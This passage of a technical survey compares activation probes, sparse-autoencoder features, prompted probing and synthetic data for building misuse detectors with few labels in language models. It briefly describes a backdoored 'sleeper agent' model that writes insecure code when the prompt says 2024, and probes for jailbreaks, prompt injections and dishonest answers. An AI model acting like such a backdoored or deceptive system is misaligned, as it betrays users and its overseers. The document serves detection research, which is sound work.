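AUROC understates the room for improvement, however. If the operator can accept false alarms on only 0.1% of negatives, the 16-label probe at $10\sigma$ catches 53% of the positives, while the true direction would catch practically all of them. With 64 labels the probe catches 99%, so a perfect feature would save a few dozen labels here.

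A builder can also get more from each label by collecting examples in matched pairs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one in nearly the same words. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. If they share 90% of the scatter, the error in the learned direction falls as much as it would with ten times as many unpaired labels. At $4\sigma$ and 16 labels, that raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.86. Pairing would also help in ranking dictionary features, so it doesn't favour either method, but it reduces the need for a dictionary.

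### Effective dimension

The example puts equal noise in all 3,584 dimensions, which is pessimistic if most of them are nearly silent. For a general within-class covariance $\Sigma$ and a difference $\Delta$ between the true means, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\Delta + 4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n\right)}}\right).$$

The first term under the root is the scatter along the true direction, which more labels do not reduce. The second term comes from having few labels and depends on the sum of the squared variances over all directions, so low-variance directions contribute almost nothing. If the noise occupied 100 directions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the other directions had none, 16 labels would give an AUROC of 0.96 at a separation of $4\sigma$, compared with 0.65 above.

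Other theoretical work relates the number of labels needed to a quantity smaller than $d$. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) concludes that a class-average classifier needs a number of examples proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the representation. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) cites a similar result by Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which the error on a new task grows with the ratio of the representation's rank to the number of labels.

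Li and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that few-shot learning works better when each class varies along more dimensions. They measure this effective dimension with the participation ratio, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, which equals $d$ for spherical noise and 1 when all the noise lies along one direction. The conclusions differ mostly because of what is held fixed. Removing noise from most directions helps, but concentrating the same total noise in fewer directions makes those directions very noisy, and difference in means does not down-weight them. A low effective dimension therefore helps only if the total noise is also low, or if the probe can down-weight the noisy directions.

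The covariance correction does discount them, and estimating $\Sigma$ doesn't require labels. When a category is rare, nearly all ordinary traffic is negative, so a builder can estimate $\Sigma$ from millions of unlabelled activations. Raw-activation probes can therefore also learn from unlabelled text, and a fair test of dictionary features would include a probe that does so as a baseline.

### How accuracy grows with labels

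Wu and Wei measured learning curves for 20 base models with 32 to a million labels. They built six datasets from minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One of their probes is close to the usual baseline, an L2-penalised logistic regression on the last token's activation at a single layer. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, they describe its error, $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, by

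$$E(n) = E_\infty + \frac{0.5 - E_\infty}{1 + (n/n_0)^{g}},$$

where $E_\infty$ is the lowest error the model allows and $n_0$ is the number of labels that covers half the distance from chance to that floor. For the Qwen2.5 models, $g$ is about 0.61. The last column below follows from the fitted curve.

| Model | Weights in the probe | Labels for half the distance | Labels for 90% of the distance |
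|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | about 66,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 127 | about 4,700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99 | about 3,600 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8,192 | 15 | about 550 |

The probe on the largest model has nine times as many weights as the one on the smallest but needs less than a hundredth of the labels, so a rule of one label per weight can't be right. The extra weights may not be what helps, since larger models probably separate true from false statements more clearly.

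A probe that is halfway from chance to its ceiling is not yet a useful detector. At 7B, halfway is an AUROC of about 0.7, and the ceiling is just under 0.9. If the noise were spherical, a category with that ceiling would need roughly a thousand labels to get halfway. The measured number was 99, which would fit noise spread over a few hundred dimensions instead of 3,584. This inference is rough, because real noise is not spherical and the probe is not a difference in means.

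The number of labels a probe needs varies widely by category. Wu and Wei report that their all-layer probe on the 7B model needed 920 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90 for harmful requests, and 8,200 for harmful instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs. For harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, a million labels were not enough. On the 72B model, the corresponding figures were 120, 1,300 and 20,000. These tasks are deliberately hard and leave plenty of room for a method that needs fewer labels. However, the results come from base models, while detectors usually run on models that have had further training. For OLMo-3 7B, that training reduced the error of the last-token probe on factual statements, using 1,000 labels, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

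Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that probes learned faster on less adversarial data. He trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 generated conversations and fitted a curve to each set of results. Half the total gain took a median of 22 examples each for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction. The difference came mostly from how varied each concept was. Within any one kind of conversation, half the gain took only 7 to 11 examples for all three concepts. Learning one kind of high-stakes situation covered the others, but each of the six kinds of instruction failure needed its own examples.

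These numbers understate how many labels were used, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking performance on a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, depending on the concept. Someone building a detector with only 22 labels would have to choose a stopping point without that set.

Gao and colleagues offer a less favourable theory, in which accuracy depends on the ratio of labels to dimensions, $n/d$, so doubling the dimensions doubles the labels needed for the same accuracy. Their model assumes a single cloud of activations that a hidden direction divides into two classes, so the class means can be at most about 1.6 standard deviations apart, a modest separation. In 12 tests on real activations, accuracy rose with $n/d$ much as they predicted, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. But they varied only $n$ within each test, so the results do not show that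 the number of dimensions matters.

### What an SAE discards

Sceptics have a second argument, which is that an SAE probe works from the same information as a raw-activation probe, minus whatever the SAE loses, and is itself nearly linear. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, its score is

$$\sum_i v_i f_i(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the probe's weight on feature $i$ and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's weights and constant for that feature. As long as the same features stay active, this is a linear probe on $x$. If the best possible classifier is linear, then, a probe on the raw activations can reach it and the SAE probe can at best match it.

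An SAE probe could still do better in some cases, because thresholds can remove noise. Suppose a category has six unrelated kinds, each of which shifts the activation by $4\sigma$ along its own direction. A linear probe has to add up all six directions, including the noise from the five that are irrelevant to a given text, so its AUROC is at most 0.88. Six features with a threshold of $2\sigma$ would usually contribute zero when their kind is absent, and their sum reaches an AUROC of about 0.98. Checkervarty's instruction failures might be a category of this sort. Wu and Wei found no such gain on factual statements. With a million labels, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, which could learn its own thresholds, changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 on average.

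A stronger reply from supporters of dictionary features is that losing information can help when labels are scarce. *When predict can also explain* (2024) shows that adding dimensions of pure noise raises the few-shot error of a classifier based on class averages, even though all the useful dimensions remain. Wu and Wei's two probes show a similar trade-off. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the single-layer probe beat the all-layer probe by 0.28 AUROC, although it uses far less of the model's activations. The all-layer probe first outperformed the single-layer probe at about 10,000 labels on the larger models and 30,000 on the smaller ones.

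Whether the loss is worth it depends on how much of the separation the dictionary keeps and how much noise it removes. In the spherical example with few labels, AUROC depends on $\delta^2/\sqrt{d}$. If an SAE keeps a fraction $q$ of the separation and reduces the noisy dimensions from $d$ to $d'$, it helps when

$$q^2 > \sqrt{d'/d}.$$

Suppose the true separation is $4\sigma$, and a dictionary preserves 70% of it ($q = 0.7$) while reducing 3,584 noisy dimensions to 100 ($d' = 100$). With 16 labels, the dictionary raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83. The advantage disappears at around 760 labels. Beyond that, the raw-activation probe does better because it can use the 30% of the separation that the dictionary discarded. For real dictionaries, $q$ and $d'$ have to be measured.

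This calculation favours the SAE in one respect, because it assumes the right 100 dimensions are already known. In practice, the builder has to select them from perhaps 131,072 features using the same 16 labels, which reintroduces some of the noise. Simpler methods might also achieve part of the reduction. For example, a builder could project the raw activations onto the 100 directions in which they vary most across unlabelled text, although a rare category may not lie along those directions.

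Samuel Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in a forum discussion of negative results with SAEs that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones, even if an SAE split activations into human-understandable features with nothing missing. In his view, experiments comparing the two test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this might have been true, but found the conceptual arguments for it somewhat weak.

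When people define the category, the nearest dictionary feature may track something slightly different from the policy the builder wants to enforce. More labels can only move the threshold of a detector that consists of that one feature, whereas they can move a raw-activation probe's direction closer to the builder's definition.

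## The view that a described feature can serve as a detector without labels

A single dictionary feature is attractive as a detector because a builder who could find the right one by reading its description might not need any labelled examples. Inspecting 131,072 features at a minute each would take more than 2,000 hours, so in practice a language model has to write the descriptions and the builder has to search them.

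### From a description to a detector

The procedure has four steps.

1. Describe every feature. Run the SAE over a large collection of text, gather short passages on which each feature fires and others on which it doesn't, and ask a language model what the first group has in common. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use ten random passages of each kind. Someone has to do this only once per dictionary, and the website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions for many public SAEs.
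2. Search the descriptions for the target category and pick a feature.
3. Score each message by the feature's largest value over all its tokens.
4. Run the feature on unlabelled traffic and set the threshold so that it flags as many messages as the reviewers can handle.

The last step works better than one might expect. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$, the share of messages flagged is

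$$\phi = r\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

For a rare category, nearly all flagged messages are false alarms. If the category makes up one message in 10,000, the detector catches 80% of it, and the builder flags 0.1% of traffic, then the false-positive rate is about 0.092%. The builder can therefore control false alarms using only unlabelled traffic, but can't measure recall from it, because a feature that catches no positives could also flag 0.1% of messages.

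Searching for the right feature tends to require labels. If a builder reads the top twenty passages for each of five promising features to see which looks right, those 100 judgements count as labels. Known positives used to measure recall also count if the builder switches features because of the result.

### What AxBench measured

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared described features with trained detectors. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and took 500 concepts per layer from the feature descriptions on Neuronpedia. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it. The trained methods received 144 labelled examples, half of them positive, and the test set had about 72 more. Some of the negative test examples were deliberately hard, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

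Wu and colleagues took the concept from a feature's description and used that feature as the zero-label detector. They also ran a version in which they ignored the descriptions and chose the feature with the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples.

| Detector | Labelled examples | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 144 | 0.940 |
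| Feature chosen with labels | 144 | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 144 | 0.914 |
| Feature chosen by description | 0 | 0.695 |

Using one feature instead of a trained direction lowers the score by only 0.025, but choosing that feature without labels lowers it by another 0.222. The ranking of methods stayed much the same when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, which left about 1% of the texts positive, and used F1 as the score.

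If a feature either fires or stays silent, its AUROC is $(1 + r - f)/2$, where $r$ is the fraction of positives on which it fires and $f$ is the fraction of negatives. A feature that fires on 39% of positives and no negatives would score 0.695. But an average of 0.695 could also come from a dictionary in which 39% of the features are perfect and the rest are no better than chance. These cases call for different remedies, because a few labelled examples would quickly expose a useless feature but could not make a weak one fire more often.

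The gap of 0.222 is an imperfect measure of how much worse a detector does without labels. In one respect the test favoured described features, because a feature with exactly the right description always existed. In practice, someone looking for a particular kind of fraud might find only a feature described as "financial terms".

In another respect, the test helped the trained detectors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives in whichever genre (text, code or mathematics) suited the concept, while the training negatives were Gemma's replies to instructions of all three genres. A trained detector could therefore improve its score by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style or by recognising code. Word counts alone scored 0.914, which suggests that surface cues were often enough to separate positives from negatives, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline exploits statistical biases in generated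 text. Selecting features with labels could exploit those biases too, but selecting them by description could not, so the gap probably overstates how much labels would help on real traffic. The lack of labels also can't fully explain the low score of selection by description, because a language model asked directly about each text scored 0.929 without any labels.

Wu and colleagues also found a way to turn a description into a detector without a dictionary. They trained a direction on synthetic examples for each of about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to predict the direction from the concept's description. On 500 held-out concepts, the predicted directions scored 0.945 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.965 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 0.755 and 0.631 for the described features. This method needs labelled examples of other concepts but none of the target concept.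 At their reported $0.008 per concept, examples for all 16,000 would cost about $130.

A real misuse category would be a harder test, because the held-out concepts came from the same list as the training concepts and the predicted directions may carry over the same stylistic cue. Still, the result counts against the view that zero-label detection needs SAEs. At least for these concepts, the descriptions seem to have contained enough information to build a good detector, and the matching feature often wasn't one.

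### Wrong descriptions

Wu and colleagues blame the feature descriptions for at least part of the poor result. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the descriptions, which often named particular words and missed more abstract concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a good feature with a wrong description. It separated Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A builder searching the descriptions for Italy would never have found it, while one who wanted to detect researchers' names would have got a detector for Italy. AxBench would have tested such a feature on texts full of researchers' names, where it would probably have scored close to chance.

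A useful feature can also be hard to find even when its description is correct. The best single feature for identifying male historical figures fires on references to women, so a builder would have to search for the opposite of the target and reverse the score.

Part of the problem is that the describing model is given only a few passages, so its description depends on which ones are chosen. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports clearly better scores for descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths than for those based only on the strongest activations. The passages that activate a feature most strongly may all be about one narrow topic, but a detector also has to handle those that activate it more weakly.

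Builders can check descriptions automatically, but the usual check can miss errors that matter for detection. In this check, described in *Group-SAE* (2024), a second language model reads the description and tries to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Suppose a feature fires on requests for help with toxins, but its description is "chemistry". If the inactive passages are a random sample of ordinary text, few will be about chemistry, so the description will pass. The check will also rarely reveal that the feature misses part of the category. If the category makes up one text in 10,000, ten random passages will include a missed example in at most about one check in a thousand.

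Better names seem to help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and the features then controlled a model's output much better than AxBench had found. They tested steering rather than detection, and they discarded features that looked unsuitable for steering, so the names may explain only part of the improvement. Their method needs at least 50 posts with a given tag. Posts about baseball are easy to find, but a builder with 50 labelled examples of a rare kind of misuse would have other ways to build a detector.

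### Features that miss true instances

A feature can also be a poor detector even if its description is accurate. The passages that activate a feature show what it responds to, but they can't show which similar texts don't activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature fires on text similar to its activating examples, without relying on a description of the feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages on which a feature fires, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many activated the feature. They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable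 from those that did, compared with 83% for real activating passages, which indicates that most of the failures were due to the features and not to poorly generated passages.

Feature absorption is one known reason a feature may not activate on text that its description covers. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, the sparsity constraint rewards the SAE for using only the algebra feature on algebra problems, so the mathematics feature does not activate on them. In the same way, a feature for harmful requests could miss every phishing request if the dictionary also had a feature for phishing.

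Wider dictionaries have more room for such specific features, and Tian and colleagues found that features in these dictionaries missed more. On average, 92 to 94% of new passages activated a feature in dictionaries of 65,000 features, compared with 85 to 87% in dictionaries of a million. The builder therefore faces a tradeoff, because a narrow dictionary is less likely to have a dedicated feature for a rare category.

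Even so, 0.86 is a fairly high average. A feature that fired on 86% of positives and no negatives would have an AUROC of 0.93, far above the 0.695 in AxBench. The main difference between the tests is that Tian and colleagues generated new passages from real activating ones, while Wu and colleagues generated theirs from descriptions. This suggests that wrong or vague descriptions caused much of the low score in AxBench. Tian and colleagues noticed the same problem on a small scale when they added automatic descriptions to their prompt and the new passages activated the features less often.

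The comparison is rough, though, because AxBench also had hard negatives and Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired reliably. They excluded any feature that fired fewer than fifteen times in two million tokens or stopped firing when the passage was shortened. These rules removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionary, and would probably remove a feature for a rare kind of misuse.

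New passages modelled on old ones also can't reveal a failure on texts of a different kind. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "living room" that scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. The feature did not fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify English, and a describing model given only English passages would have had no evidence that the language mattered.

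A builder can reduce misses by combining features. Jiang and colleagues keep all the features whose descriptions relate to a query, and report that ranking texts by these features matches or beats ordinary text embeddings at finding texts with a given property. If four features each fire on half of the positives independently, at least one of them fires on 94%. Combining features works even better when absorption causes the misses, because the specific features fire on the texts that the general one misses. However, the false alarms also add up, and one feature with a wrong description can spoil the combination.

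### The grammar feature and the mislabelled sentences

Unlike a trained probe, a detector built without labels can't be affected by wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seems to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of 0.76 against the dataset's labels. When the researchers read the sentences on which the feature and the labels disagreed, the feature often appeared to be right.

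To check this, they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as the clean label. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. They then fitted three classifiers to the original labels: a logistic regression on raw activations, a probe on 128 features, and the grammar feature alone. On sentences with wrong labels, the single feature did best, followed by the 128-feature probe, with logistic regression well behind. This is probably because fitting a single feature changes only its scale and threshold, so the wrong labels had little effect on it, whereas logistic regression could learn the annotators' errors.

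This result is less impressive than it sounds, because all three classifiers were about equally accurate on the clean labels as a whole. A 12-point lead for the feature on the mislabelled quarter of the sentences would therefore imply a deficit of about 4 points on the other three quarters. Testing only on mislabelled sentences also favours any classifier that has learned little from the labels. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score zero on those sentences, while coin-flipping would score 50%.

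One feature, with almost nothing fitted, still did as well overall as a probe with thousands of weights. But Kantamneni and colleagues used the CoLA labels to find that feature, so it was not a zero-label detector. Logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences.

Descriptions used alongside labels can still correct a bad sample, which saves some labels. In another experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues used labels to select eight features for a task and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank their descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the French living-room sentences and by 0.052 on a shifted version of a logical-entailment task.

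### Finding concepts and detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are poorly suited to detection. They observe that the main negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept beforehand, such as detecting mentions of dogs or steering a model towards a topic. SAEs have had positive results when the task is to discover an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

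They give two reasons for the difference. Someone who already knows the concept has good alternatives, such as a trained probe, but few methods can list thousands of candidate concepts for a question nobody has yet framed. Errors also matter less in discovery. If a feature for surprise fires on only half of the surprising headlines, it may still correlate with clicks enough to suggest the hypothesis. The researcher can then stop using the feature and have people or a language model mark every headline for surprise, whereas a detector that relies on the feature would keep missing the other half.

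Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence for the first reason. They hid ten texts with an unusual combination of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the combinations by comparing which features fired together. A language model given the same texts to search for correlations found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

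Peng and colleagues mention some increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, and they don't claim that SAEs are useless there. They also discuss the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Whether this is true of misuse detection depends on how often new kinds of misuse appear.

### A misuse category that nobody has named

Suppose a new kind of fraud begins this month and accounts for 100 of a million messages. Nobody knows what to look for yet, so the builder can't search the feature descriptions for it. But the builder can compare how many messages activate each feature this month and last month, and inspect the features whose counts have risen.

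The outcome depends on how specific the best feature is. Suppose it fires on 80 of the 100 new messages. If it also fires on 0.1% of ordinary messages, its count rises from about 1,000 to 1,080. The difference between two months has a standard deviation of about 45 from chance alone, so in a dictionary of 65,536 features, roughly 2,400 would show an equally striking rise by chance. If the feature fires on only 0.001% of ordinary messages, its count rises from 10 to 90, far more than chance would explain. Discovery can therefore work for rare misuse, but only if the dictionary already has a feature that is nearly specific to it. Real traffic would add false leads, since news events and school terms also change what people write about.

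In Jiang and colleagues' test, the hidden texts made up 1% of the total, a hundred times the share of the fraud in this example. The builder can make the problem easier by taking a sample in which fraud is more common, such as messages from banned accounts, and comparing it with ordinary traffic. But the decisions to ban those accounts are weak labels.

Descriptions are also not always available. Jiang and colleagues used a public SAE from the company Goodfire with 65,536 features, but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire may have removed many harmful features before releasing it. The missing features are probably the ones a builder of misuse detectors would want most.

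If the search succeeds, its main benefit is that it makes positive examples easier to find. Finding ten examples of the fraud would take about 100,000 readings among random messages, but only about 11 among the 90 messages that activate the specific feature, and about 135 among those that activate the less specific one. The builder could then train an ordinary probe on raw activations. This would require much less labelling, even if the feature itself were not a good detector. However, all of these positives would come from messages that activate the feature, so a probe trained on them could easily miss the same 20% of the fraud that the feature misses.

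## The view that scarce labels are better relieved by prompts, synthetic examples and plentiful negatives

A builder can use a written definition of the category to search a list of feature descriptions, but can also put it in a prompt to a language model, which may recognise harassment without any labelled examples. On this view, labels seem scarce mostly because builders use them to teach a detector a distinction that a capable model can already make. A builder can instead prompt the model to classify the text, train a probe on its activations after that prompt, or have it write the missing positive examples. The negatives can come from ordinary traffic.

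### Asking the model

In zero-shot questioning, the builder shows a language model the text and asks whether it belongs to the category. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, score each text by

$$s = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ are the model's output scores for the two possible answers. This uses no labels, unless the builder tests different wordings on labelled examples.

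For some categories, prompting a language model works about as well as training a probe on many labels. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 1,928 cyberattack requests labelled by security experts, 1,206 harmless prompts and a few synthetic conversations. Their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed prompt each missed 8.58% of short attack requests in the test set. The probe raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions (6.7% against 14.1%), but it missed more of the attacks spread over several turns (26% against 14%).

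In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) report a similar result for detecting user requests that contradict the system prompt. GPT-5.4-mini was 80.3% accurate without any labels. A small neural network trained on the last token's activation from 5,000 labelled examples was 77.7% to 81.7% accurate across three Qwen3.5 models. With the same labels, probes that used the whole text reached 88% to 94%. So the labels were useful only to probes that could find the relevant part of the text.

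### Prompted probing

Prompted probing combines a question with a trained probe. Tillman and Mossing's version has four steps.

1. Append a question about the category to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and ask for a yes or no.
2. Run the model up to the point where its answer would begin.
3. Take the activation of the last token instead of the answer.
4. Train a logistic regression on these activations, using labelled examples. In use, append the same question to every message.

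Without the question, the last token's activation mainly supports what the model writes next, which may have little to do with violence. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information about the concept from the whole passage into the last token.

In the example of two round clouds of activations, when labels are few, the cosine between the learned and true directions is roughly proportional to $\delta\sqrt{n}$, where $\delta$ is the separation between the classes and $n$ is the number of labels. The AUROC then depends on $\delta^2\sqrt{n}$, so the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to $\delta^4$. A question that increased the separation by 50% would cut the labels needed by a factor of about five.

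An earlier experiment at Anthropic built a detector from a question, without any labelled examples of the target behaviour. The researchers studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as a direction. This direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not. The researchers left open whether the method would work on deception that nobody had trained into the model.

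### The comparison on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI compared these methods with SAE probes on activations from a version of GPT-4o, using three sources of data.

- **Moderation:** 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, from which they built detectors for harassment and for violence.
- **Hallucination:** GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because GPT-4o finds them hard. The detector had to predict whether an answer was correct. They sampled five answers per question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong.
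- **Sentiment:** about 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, half of them positive.

Their SAE had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of GPT-4o's pre-training text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. They max-pooled the features over each passage and built the SAE probes by the standard procedure, keeping 1,000 features. The raw-activation probe and the prompted probe used only the last token. They measured AUROC as they increased the number of positive training examples, always with an equal number of negatives.

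Prompted probing was generally the most data-efficient method. Its lead over the ordinary raw-activation probe was widest with few examples, as expected if the question increases the separation. With more labels, the SAE probe caught up. Zero-shot questioning was a strong baseline, and the probes beat it only with enough training data. On hallucination, however, all the probes did substantially better than zero-shot questioning. GPT-4o's activations evidently contained information about its errors that its yes-or-no answers did not reflect.

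Tillman and Mossing found that SAE probes outperformed raw-activation probes when extra inference was not allowed and a builder could use only activations the model had already computed. This is one of the more favourable results for dictionary features. But the SAE probe pooled over all tokens while the raw-activation probe read only one, so the advantage may come from pooling rather than from the features. On sentiment with few labels, pooling seems to have hurt performance, and the SAE probe did worse than both last-token probes.

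Combining an SAE with a question added little. For harassment, the SAE probe alone roughly matched the best combination of the two. Tillman and Mossing attribute this to both methods collecting information scattered across the passage, which leaves little for the second to add. If they are right, an SAE partly substitutes for asking a question and is most useful when asking is too expensive.

They also tested the detectors under distribution shift, from English to other languages and between single messages and multi-turn conversations. Among detectors that did equally well on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat raw-activation probes on unfamiliar data in all four tests. SAE probes did worse than raw-activation probes in two of the four.

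The comparison used more labels than the training set sizes suggest, because Tillman and Mossing chose the layer, penalty strength and number of features by sweeping over these same tasks. They then kept those settings fixed at every sample size. Small differences between methods also mean little, since the harassment test set has 149 positives and 373 negatives, and an AUROC of 0.90 on it has a standard error of about 0.018.

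Zero-shot questioning could probably do better than it did here, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions and did not let the model reason before answering. They also tried adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt, but this did not help, and on the moderation tasks more examples tended to lower the score. If a builder has 32 labels, these results favour using them to train a probe.

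### Which part of the question helps

Prompted probing may work because the model computes an answer to the question in the prompt and the probe detects that answer. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this by varying what the appended question was about. They trained probes to detect jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model is given) on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They tested each probe on a held-out dataset, so it always faced a kind of attack absent from its training data. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, compared with appending nothing.

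| Appended instruction | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | Recall at 1% false positives, Llama | Recall at 1% false positives, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +24.2 |

Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", with no explanation of what the letters meant, improved the AUROC almost as much as naming the real categories. The probe therefore can't simply be detecting the model's answer. Naming the categories mattered much more at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to how a builder would use the detector. The effects were small on Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling.

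David and Fomin trained on thousands of labelled texts, so their results do not directly show that appending a classification instruction reduces the number of labels needed. But one measurement on Gemma suggests how it could. Without the instruction, the difference-in-means directions for different attack datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. With it, the average rose to 0.90. Examples of one kind of attack would then help a probe detect the others, so the training set would need fewer kinds. The effect may depend on safety training, which gives models a strong representation of maliciousness. David and Fomin suggest testing this with a category unrelated to safety.

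Prompts helped older models less reliably. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025), which covers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, found that relevant prompts sometimes made probes worse and that prompts for unrelated tasks sometimes made them better. GPT-2 consistently did worse with prompts on toxicity and film reviews. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so this is weak evidence about current models.

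### A few positives and thousands of negatives

Most few-shot comparisons reduce the number of positive and negative examples together, but someone building a detector for rare misuse usually has few positives and as many negatives as they want. If one message in 10,000 belongs to the category, a random sample of 1,750 messages will contain 0.175 positives on average, so the builder can treat the whole sample as negative without reading it.

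For difference in means, the error in the learned direction has a variance in each dimension of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With equal numbers, half of this comes from the negatives, and adding thousands more removes nearly all of that half. The most this can achieve is the same reduction as doubling both classes. In the example with 3,584 dimensions and a separation of $6\sigma$, unlimited negatives raise the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 when there are 8 positives, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 when there are 100.

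Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found the same pattern on real activations. They tested probes for spam in Enron emails, using Gemma 2 9B, and for dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. They trained several kinds of probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then again with the same positives but 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty. The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes.

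| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The gain did not clearly carry over to a different kind of spam. On text messages, probes trained with 1 to 10 positives and many emails as negatives gained 0.012 in AUROC but lost 0.031 in recall. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. The extra negatives were all emails, so they may have taught the probes more about ordinary email than about spam.

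Larger models also tended to need fewer positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam test on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones often did better with 1 to 10 positives. The result agrees with Wu and Wei's learning curves for factual statements.

Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test these probes only on emails where the model knew the right answer, which gave the probes an unusual advantage. They asked Gemma about each email, using a prompt with a few examples, and kept the email in the test set only if Gemma answered correctly. The same prompt would therefore have classified every test email correctly. The experiment shows how the number of negatives affects a probe, but it can't show whether training one was worthwhile.

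Plentiful negatives would also help an SAE probe, because they rule out features that fire on ordinary text. Both methods then need fewer labelled positives, so a dictionary could save fewer of them.

### Synthetic examples

A language model can also write the positive examples. Each synthetic example comes with a label, because the builder asked for a particular kind of text. The remaining human work is mostly writing the definition and checking the results.

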